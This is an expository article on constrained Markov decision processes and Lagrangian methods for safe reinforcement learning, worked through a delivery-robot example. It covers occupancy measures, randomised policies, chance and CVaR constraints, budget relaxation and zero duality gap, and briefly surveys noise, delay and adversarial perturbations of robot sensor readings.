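# Constrained Markov decision processes and Lagrangian methods for safe reinforcement learning, and their sensitivity to perturbed observations

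## Reinforcement learning, safety costs and what the agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, control robots and tune language models.

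Safe reinforcement learning tracks a safety cost alongside the reward and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the field's prevalent formalism. Most practical algorithms use Lagrangian relaxation, which adds the cost to the objective as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight until the agent stays within the limit. Much of this training happens in simulators, where the agent's observations can be exact. Real sensors are noisy and delayed, and someone may tamper with them, so an agent that stayed within the limit with exact observations may exceed it when they are slightly wrong.

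### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the present that affects the future. For a car, the state might include its position and speed and those of nearby vehicles. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as steering or braking, and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

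A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In current practice the policy is a neural network with the state as its input. The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

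The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the randomness in the environment and the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains that the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite when the task has no end and favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step, so the agent looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of two seconds, which is short for a car on a motorway.

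Two further functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage, which is positive if the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Nobody can compute these functions exactly for a realistic robot, so the algorithms estimate them. Training usually maintains one neural network for the policy and a second, called the critic, that approximates the policy's value function, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes. The critic learns from the rewards that the agent collects, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on that experience.

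The most common way to improve the policy is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with a positive estimated advantage more probable and the others less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the version that most safe-learning experiments build on. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each action taken, makes several passes of updates over that batch, and then discards it and collects a new one. Repeated passes over the same data can change the policy far too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio has moved more than a set amount, typically 0.2, from 1 in the direction that improves the objective. This limit is called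 clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, in large part because performance collapsed on one task. PPO remains a default choice for robots. *PGTT* (2025), for example, uses it to train a legged robot to cross stairs.

### Why safety gets its own number

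Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens may not make an agent safe. OpenAI explained the problem when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy.

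The right fine for a collision is hard to choose because it depends on the city and its traffic. Suppose each trip earns a reward of 10, and reckless driving adds two trips and one collision a day. Recklessness then increases the total reward if the fine is below 20 and reduces it if the fine is above 20. If recklessness added three trips instead, that threshold would be 30. The designer knows how many collisions are acceptable, but cannot work out the right fine from that number before training.

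Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, make this their first objection to a fixed penalty: too small, and the agent learns unsafe behaviour; too large, and it may learn nothing at all. Their second objection concerns the training period. Even a penalty that yields a safe policy in the end places no limit on the damage done along the way, which matters if the learning takes place on real roads. Their remedy is to keep two accounts. The reward $r$ measures the task, a separate cost $c(s,a)$ measures harm or hazard, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the cost return

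$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,c(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, c(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

The algorithm must then find the penalty. Cost has its own value functions, $V_c^\pi$ and $Q_c^\pi$, defined the same way as those for reward, and usually its own critic.

Critics of this approach point out that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not remove this problem, but reply that people can supply data for learning a cost function as they can for a reward function. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is assembling. The conjecture is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. The case for keeping cost separate from reward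 does not depend on it, because combining the two requires guessing the size of the penalty even if the cost function is perfect.

### A delivery robot in a corridor

A small example shows most of what can go right and wrong. A delivery robot works in a corridor. At each step it finds the corridor clear or crowded, each with probability 1/2 and independently of earlier steps. It then drives fast or slow. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and driving slow earns 0. Driving fast in a crowded corridor has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost.

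| Corridor | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Clear | Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded | Fast | 1 | 1 |
| Crowded | Slow | 0 | 0 |

The long-run average cost per step may be at most 0.1, so the limit still allows some fast runs through a crowd.

The example has two states and two actions, so a policy that depends only on the current state is defined by two numbers, the probabilities of driving fast when the corridor is clear and when it is crowded. A robot that always drives slowly stays within the limit but earns no reward, while one that always drives fast earns 1 per step at an average cost of 0.5, five times the limit.

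The next corridor does not depend on the robot's current action, so each action affects only the current step's reward and cost. Driving fast always earns exactly 1 more reward than driving slow, and in a crowded corridor it also adds exactly 1 to the cost. In real tasks, an action can also affect later steps. A car that brakes late may incur a cost several seconds afterwards, and a critic has to learn to predict that cost.

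If a policy's expected cost is the same at every step, a limit on the average cost can be converted into a limit on the discounted total by dividing it by $1-\gamma$. An average of 0.1 per step corresponds to a discounted total of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The true state and the observation

So far we have assumed that the policy receives the true state of the corridor, crowded or clear. In reality, it acts on an observation, which is what the robot's camera and software report. If the corridor is crowded but the observation is "clear", the robot does whatever its policy prescribes for a clear corridor. The cost still depends on the true state, but the robot's own log would show only an ordinary fast run through an empty corridor.

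*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between the true state and what the agent observes with a car that uses satellite navigation. If the position reading is wrong, the car plans its route from the wrong position and may hit a wall. The error changes the car's estimate of its position, but not the actual position of the car or the wall. An observation perturbation likewise changes only the agent's input. A heavier load or a wet floor instead changes the transition probabilities, so the agent observes the state correctly but its actions no longer have the effects it learned to expect.

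Observations can also be incomplete without being wrong. A robot in a maze sees only the passage in front of it, and two passages may look alike. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces each possible reading with a fixed probability, and a good agent combines its past readings into a belief about where it is. This model fits sensor noise with known statistics well, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not fit worst-case errors, because fixed probabilities cannot describe errors that do the most harm to a particular policy, whether by design or by chance.

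Sensor noise is the most familiar source of error, and robot designers routinely add it to their simulations so that the policy learns to cope with it. The simulator can also provide noise-free readings. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulator for training robots from camera images, the locomotion policies learn from noisy joint readings, while the critic receives both the noisy and the noise-free ones. The deployed policy has only noisy readings, but the robot no longer needs the critic, which is used only during training.

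Delay is a less obvious perturbation and can be more harmful. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, defines an observation delay of $\tau$ steps as the agent receiving $o_t = s_{t-\tau}$, a reading that was correct when the sensor took it. Over a network, the delay also varies and some readings never arrive. In the experiments in *Homeward* (2026), which used simulated robots that act from camera images, policies that received images and joint positions a quarter of a second old lost 15 to 48 points in performance. They planned from a position the robot had already left, so they repeated movements it had just made.

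A third source of error is the processing between the sensor and the policy. In many robots, a separate perception system finds the people and obstacles in the raw images and passes a list of them to the policy. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites both sensor error and such upstream inaccuracy as reasons to study the problem. Perception errors can be large, since the system may miss a pedestrian entirely rather than misplace them by a few centimetres.

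Finally, an attacker may deliberately alter the sensor readings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that requires neither access to the victim's network nor the ability to query it. The attacker starts with recordings of the robot behaving safely and practises in an environment with the same task. From these, the attacker infers what the robot avoids and computes small changes to the sensor readings that steer the robot towards it.

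These sources call for different remedies, and a policy hardened against one may not withstand another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust learning algorithms and several standard ones under 273 configurations of disturbance, with observation errors, delays and changed dynamics as separate categories. The robust methods did better on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew, and the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it was strong. The two methods in their collection that combine robustness with a safety budget both target changed dynamics rather than wrong observations.

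### The perturbation radius

An agent cannot be expected to cope with readings that bear no relation to the truth, so any analysis has to limit how wrong they may be. The usual limit is a perturbation radius $\epsilon$. If the true state is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, the agent may receive any observation $\tilde{s}$ in the set

$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : |\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } i\}.$$

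Each coordinate of the observation may be off by at most $\epsilon$, and all of them may be off at once. Some papers use a different distance, such as Euclidean distance, which allows a large error in one coordinate only if the others are nearly right. An adversary, written $\nu$, is a rule that picks one observation from the set for each true state. The term applies whether the errors come from an attacker or represent the worst case of ordinary noise.

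Two experiments that both report a radius of $\epsilon = 0.1$ may allow quite different physical errors, because the physical size of $\epsilon$ depends on the units and scaling of the observations. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) gives error ranges for a humanoid robot's sensors of up to 0.1 radians for each joint angle and up to 0.5 radians per second for each joint velocity. A single $\epsilon$ can stand for both only after rescaling. Dividing the angles by 0.1 and the velocities by 0.5 makes $\epsilon = 1$ the full range for each.

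The humanoid's designers draw each error at random from its range. An adversary with the same ranges chooses the most harmful combination, which random draws will almost never find. If harm requires each of 20 independent readings to err in a particular direction, noise equally likely to fall either way produces that pattern about once in a million steps. A policy can therefore pass a long test with random noise and still perform badly under the worst errors in the same ranges.

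Some real errors do not fit inside a small radius. The error caused by a delay depends on the robot's speed. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains a legged robot that explores mazes using terrain readings up to 60 milliseconds old, in which time a robot moving at one metre per second covers 6 centimetres. In a quarter of a second it would cover 25 centimetres. The missed pedestrian fits only if the radius is large enough to make a person disappear. The delivery robot's corridor reading has only two possible values, 0 for "clear" and 1 for "crowded", so any radius below 1 changes nothing, and a radius of 1 allows the reading to be wrong at every step.

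## The constrained Markov decision process and its best policies

Formally, a constrained Markov decision process poses the problem

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and a feasible policy is optimal if no other feasible policy has a higher reward return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one cost is enough to show most of the theory.

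The formulation is older than safe reinforcement learning and comes from operations research. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* lists early uses in communication networks, where Lazar, and later Hsiao and Lazar, maximised the traffic a network could carry while limiting delays. The classical theory assumes the transition probabilities are known, so the best policy can be computed rather than learned by trial and error. Altman and Shwartz (1991) recount in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that Derman, and then Hordijk and Kallenberg, used linear programming to compute it for finitely many states and actions. The standard reference is now Altman's (1999) book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which develops the theory for finite state spaces and then extends it to infinite ones.

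### The linear programme

A linear programme maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve very large ones. The constrained problem does not look linear at first. The probability of reaching a given state at step 2 depends on the product of the action probabilities at steps 0 and 1, so $J_r$ and $J_c$ are complicated functions of the policy. They become simple if we describe the policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This is the occupancy measure:

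$$q_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. If the task ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at the last step.

Each visit to $(s,a)$ contributes the same reward $r(s,a)$, discounted by its date, so the returns are weighted sums of the entries:

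$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} q_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} q_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $q$. But not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Splitting the sum over time into the first step and all later ones gives one equation for each state $s$:

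$$\sum_a q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} q(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. These are the flow constraints. The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts starts there and arrivals from other steps. The whole problem is then to maximise $\sum q(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over non-negative $q$, subject to the flow constraints and the budget $\sum q(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$.

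To get a policy back from a solution, divide the visits in which the agent takes an action by all visits to the state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} q(s,a')}.$$

In states that are never visited, the policy can choose any action. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, proves that this policy's occupancy measure is exactly $q$. Once the policy is fixed, the flow constraints form a system of linear equations with a single solution. Both $q$ and the policy's occupancy measure solve this system, so they are equal. The occupancy measure of an agent that remembers its whole past satisfies the same flow constraints, so some memoryless policy has the same reward and cost returns as that agent. Memory therefore doesn't help in this problem, though it becomes useful under some stricter constraints.

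The programme requires the reward and the cost to share a discount factor, because each discount factor gives a different occupancy measure. Feinberg proved in 2000 that when there are many constraints, all with different discount factors, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. The programme also requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every pair of state and action. A robot with 20 sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, has $10^{20}$ states. Practical algorithms therefore train a neural network instead, with a multiplier that weights the cost against the reward.

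### The delivery robot's best policy

The delivery robot's corridor is clear or crowded with probability 1/2 whatever the robot does, so the flow constraints reduce to two equations:

$$q(\text{clear, fast}) + q(\text{clear, slow}) = 0.5, \qquad q(\text{crowded, fast}) + q(\text{crowded, slow}) = 0.5.$$

The reward per step is $q(\text{clear, fast}) + q(\text{crowded, fast})$, and the budget requires $q(\text{crowded, fast}) \le 0.1$. Driving fast in a clear corridor uses none of the budget, so the robot should always do it, and it should drive fast in a crowded corridor as often as the budget allows. The solution is therefore $q(\text{clear, fast}) = 0.5$ and $q(\text{crowded, fast}) = 0.1$. Since the corridor is crowded in half of all steps, the robot should drive fast in a crowded corridor with probability $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$.

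| When clear | When crowded | Reward per step | Cost per step | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast | Slow | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Slow | Fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Fast | Fast | 1.0 | 0.5 | No |
| Fast | Fast with probability 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes |

The first four rows list every deterministic policy, and the best feasible one earns 0.5. Randomising raises this to 0.6 and uses the entire budget. Ignoring the constraint would earn 1.0, so the corridor is a tempting problem, meaning that some policy that exceeds the budget earns more than the best policy that stays within it.

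### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and Altman and Shwartz identify its corners with the deterministic policies. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. But the budget cuts through the polytope, creating new corners partway along the old edges. In the corridor, the new corner lies a fifth of the way from "slow when crowded" to "always fast".

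With one budget, some optimal policy mixes two actions in at most one state and acts deterministically in all the others. At a corner of a linear programme's feasible region, there are at most as many positive variables as constraints. Here there is one flow constraint per state plus one budget, so $q$ has at most one more positive entry than there are states. Each state that the agent visits has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most one for a second action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. There is also an optimal policy that stops randomising after some step, whereas the robot above keeps tossing its coin for as long as it works.

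For long-run averages, the matching result in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* is that $K$ constraints never require randomising in more than $K$ states. It assumes that no deterministic policy creates two or more separate sets of states that the agent can't leave. A small example from Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this assumption is needed. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. The optimal policy chooses between its two options with equal probability everywhere, so it randomises in three states with only two constraints. The assumption fails because an agent that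 always stays in a region never leaves the first one it enters. No deterministic policy is feasible here, because an agent that always leaves the base in the same direction never returns to the other region.

Randomising has practical drawbacks. The blog post points out that a company may struggle to explain why it chose at random what to show a customer, and that the same applies to a self-driving car. Seeded random numbers make such decisions reproducible, but not easier to justify to someone they harmed. In the corridor, requiring a deterministic policy reduces the reward by a sixth. In other problems, the loss can be as large as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

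Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem much harder to compute. The post shows this with a classic puzzle, which asks whether a map of $N$ cities and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every city exactly once. Cities become states, roads become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. A deterministic agent that completes such a trip is home every $N$ steps and earns a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and no other deterministic agent earns that amount. An upper and a lower bound on the return can restrict it to exactly this value, so finding a feasible deterministic policy is at least as hard as the puzzle, which is NP-hard. If randomised policies are allowed, the problem is again a linear programme.

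### What a limit on an average leaves open

$J_c$ is an average over episodes, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose the delivery robot works shifts of 100 steps, so that its budget is 10 per shift, and always drives fast when the corridor is clear. Here are four rules for crowded corridors:

| Rule when crowded | Average reward | Average cost | Shifts that cost more than 10 | Average cost of the worst 10% of shifts |
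|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.2 at each step | 60 | 10 | 42% | 15.5 |
| Always fast in a random fifth of shifts, slow in the rest | 60 | 10 | 20% | 54 |
| Fast until the shift has cost 10, then slow | 60 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Always slow | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The first three rules all solve the constrained problem, which gives no reason to prefer one to another. But under the second rule, every fifth shift costs about five times the budget. Even the first rule, which the linear programme returns, goes over 10 in two shifts out of five.

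Costs can be rarer and larger than this. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and cost $L$ in the rest. Its expected cost is $0.05L$, so with a budget of 10, $L$ can be as high as 200. Because costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of 10 cannot exceed 200 in 5% or more of episodes.

Good episodes can also offset bad ones. In a two-state example from the blog post, an agent starts on the left or on the right, and a second score must average at least zero. Starting on the right adds 1 to that score. Moving from left to right earns reward but subtracts 1, and staying on the left changes nothing. An agent that always starts on the left must never move. If it starts there only three times in four, it can move in up to a third of those episodes, because the starts on the right offset the moves. What it may do on the left thus depends on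 how often it starts on the right. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, a single policy is best from every starting state. Shakerinava (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise finds that optimal policies in constrained problems lack many of the desirable properties they have with a single reward.

Standard evaluations report the average cost, so they miss all of this. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes and call a policy tail-safe only if that figure is within the budget. They test five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks to find policies that meet the budget on average but are not tail-safe.

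### Stricter constraints

Write $C$ for the total cost of a single episode, so that $J_c = \mathbb{E}[C]$. A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go over budget:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, the robot's second rule passes and its first rule fails, even though the second produces much worse shifts, because the constraint depends on how many episodes exceed $d$, not on how far they exceed it. This suits cases with a clear point of failure, such as a collision, where the severity beyond that point matters little. In such cases, engineers often use a state-based version, which requires that the probability of the agent entering an unsafe region at any time in the episode is at most $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies constraints of this kind on humanoid and aerial robots.

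This version is hard to optimise directly because it concerns the whole episode at once. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way round it, which relies on the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever enters the unsafe region}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps spent there}].$$

The right side is an ordinary expected cost, so a budget of $\delta$ on it guarantees the chance constraint. But this budget can make the policy more cautious than necessary. If an agent that enters the region typically stays for 50 steps, a budget of 0.01 limits the chance of entering to 1 in 5,000, even though the designer would have accepted 1 in 100.

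Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of how bad the bad episodes are. At confidence level $\alpha$, it is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes, and the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{z}\Big\{ z + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\,0)\big]\Big\} \le d.$$

The best $z$ is the cost at which the tail begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. The last column of the table above gives the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is 15.5 for the first rule and 54 for the second. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) developed learning algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints. Some of these add the agent's running total of cost to the state, since that total determines how much more cost the agent can incur within the limit.

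The constraint can also require every episode to stay within the budget, $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a limit on the average in a minimal example. At each step the agent either goes left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If damage may average at most 5, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6. It then does no damage in one episode out of six and more than 10 units in about 13% of episodes. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because if it has any positive probability of going left, it may go left six times in a row. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this problem. *Saute RL* (2022) uses a similar augmentation with neural-network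 policies.

The delivery robot's third rule is a policy of this kind, and it earns no less reward than the first. The corridor is an unusually easy case because the robot can always avoid further cost by slowing down. Where chance alone can cause harm, there may be no policy that satisfies a limit with probability 1. The rule also depends on an accurate count, and the robot does not deduct the cost if it mistakes a crowd for an empty corridor.

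A state-by-state constraint removes averaging altogether. It sets a ceiling $\xi$ on the cost of each step:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

With any ceiling below 1, the robot must always drive slowly through crowds, which lowers its reward by 10 per shift. Wachi and colleagues associate this form with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the agent must stay safe even while learning.

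Despite these options, most of the field has kept to limits on the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues point to convenience, since the expected cost has the same structure as the expected reward and the same value functions and algorithms work for both. Computational difficulty is a weaker reason than it used to be. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives one polynomial-time algorithm for expectation, chance and probability-one constraints, provided a small additive error is acceptable. However, it applies to problems with an explicit model, and the large robotics experiments still use the expectation.

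### Choosing the budget, and budgets that no policy can keep

The theory assumes that the budget $d$ is given. With a single cost, designers can in principle check whether $d$ is achievable by finding the policy that minimises the cost, ignoring reward, and seeing whether the minimum is at most $d$. In practice, they often do not know what is achievable or how much reward they would lose with a tighter budget.

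In the corridor, the best reward per step is $0.5 + d$ for a limit $d$ between 0 and 0.5 per step, and 1 for any higher limit. The shape of this curve is typical. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward never falls as the limit rises, and that it is concave, so each equal increase in the limit adds no more reward than the one before. The slope of the curve at a given limit is the rate at which loosening the safety constraint raises the best reward, and it equals the Lagrange multiplier.

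Ding and colleagues use this curve to choose the budget during training. The designer states a nominal budget, which may be impossible, and a price $h(u)$ for exceeding it by $u$. The algorithm then chooses the policy and the relaxation together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\ J_r(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d + u.$$

If the penalty on $u$ rises more steeply as $u$ grows, the budget expands until one more unit would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. They call this point a resilient equilibrium, by analogy with ecosystems that adapt to disruption, and prove that their two algorithms converge to an optimal policy and relaxation.

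Suppose driving slowly through a crowd also has a cost, of 0.5. The lowest possible average cost is then 0.25 per step, so a limit of 0.1 is infeasible. Each unit of average cost above 0.25 adds 2 units of reward. If raising the limit by $u$ carries a penalty of $h(u) = 5u^2$, the marginal penalty is $10u$, which matches this gain at $u = 0.2$. The limit therefore rises to 0.3, and the robot drives fast in a fifth of crowded corridors. With twice the penalty, the limit rises only to 0.25, and the robot always slows down for crowds.

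The method helps most when the budget was a rough guess. Ding and colleagues give the example of several users who share a fixed total, where nobody knows in advance how to divide it. The method is less suitable when the budget represents a real safety requirement. The designer must choose $h$, which brings back some of the difficulty of setting a penalty for collisions. In the first version of the example, the robot exceeds even the unavoidable cost because the extra reward outweighs the penalty from $h$. If 0.1 was the most that the people in the corridor should have to bear, the designer needs to know that no policy can meet that limit, so that someone can change the robot or the route.

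## The Lagrangian relaxation and when it gives the right answer

Instead of solving the linear programme, practical algorithms put a price on cost. They charge the agent $\lambda$ units of reward for each unit of cost and let it maximise what is left. The full objective is the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and the price $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The term $\lambda d$ is a credit for the cost that the budget allows. It is the same for every policy, so for a fixed multiplier, maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, and PPO or any other standard algorithm can work on it. The method is a relaxation because the agent may now exceed the budget if the extra reward covers the charge.

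*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price that rises while the cost is above the budget and can fall once the cost is safely below it. This only helps if some value of the multiplier makes the agent keep the cost within the budget.

### The dual function

The dual function gives the most the agent can achieve at each price:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

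It is never below $P^*$, the best reward return of any feasible policy. To see this, let $\pi^*$ be an optimal feasible policy. Since $J_c(\pi^*) \le d$,

$$D(\lambda) \ \ge\ L(\pi^*,\lambda) \ =\ P^* + \lambda\,(d - J_c(\pi^*)) \ \ge\ P^*.$$

This is weak duality. The dual problem is to find the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and $P^*$. If the gap is zero, strong duality holds.

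For any fixed policy $\pi$, $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$ with slope $d - J_c(\pi)$. The dual function is the highest of these lines at each $\lambda$, so it is convex, however complicated the policies are. It has only one variable per constraint. If the best policy at the current $\lambda$ exceeds the budget, its line slopes downwards, and a small increase in $\lambda$ lowers the bound.

For the delivery robot, it is easiest to count reward and cost per step, with $d = 0.1$. Driving fast in a clear corridor costs nothing, so the robot does it at any price and earns 0.5 per step from it. In a crowded corridor, driving fast earns $1-\lambda$ after the charge, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda < 1$. Adding the credit of $0.1\lambda$ gives

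$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5(1-\lambda) + 0.1\lambda = 1 - 0.4\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1,\\ 0.5 + 0.1\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

| $\lambda$ | Best action when crowded | $D(\lambda)$ | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Fast | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Either | 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Slow | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 |
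| 2 | Slow | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

The minimum is 0.6, at $\lambda^* = 1$. The linear programme also gave 0.6, so the duality gap is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

In many optimisation problems, even the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian relaxation is above the true optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two are equal in constrained MDPs, including those with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is below the budget.

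The textbook guarantee of a zero gap applies to convex problems, and this problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent must go through two doors in a row to earn a reward of 1, and can give up at either door. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always goes through earns 1 and one that always gives up earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities produces an agent that goes through each door with probability 1/2, which earns only 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures instead produces a policy that goes through the first door half the time and the second door always, because only the agent that always goes through reaches the second door. This policy earns 1/2.

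The proof relies on this property. Let $P(b)$ be the best reward return with a budget of $b$, and take the best policies for two different budgets. Any weighted average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages. That policy is feasible for the averaged budget, so $P$ is a concave curve. At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and is nowhere below it. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of that line at the actual budget $d$. Then for every policy $\pi$,

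$$J_r(\pi) \ \le\ P(J_c(\pi)) \ \le\ P^* + \lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

and moving the last term to the left shows that $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le P^*$. Hence $D(\lambda^*) \le P^*$, and weak duality supplies the reverse inequality.

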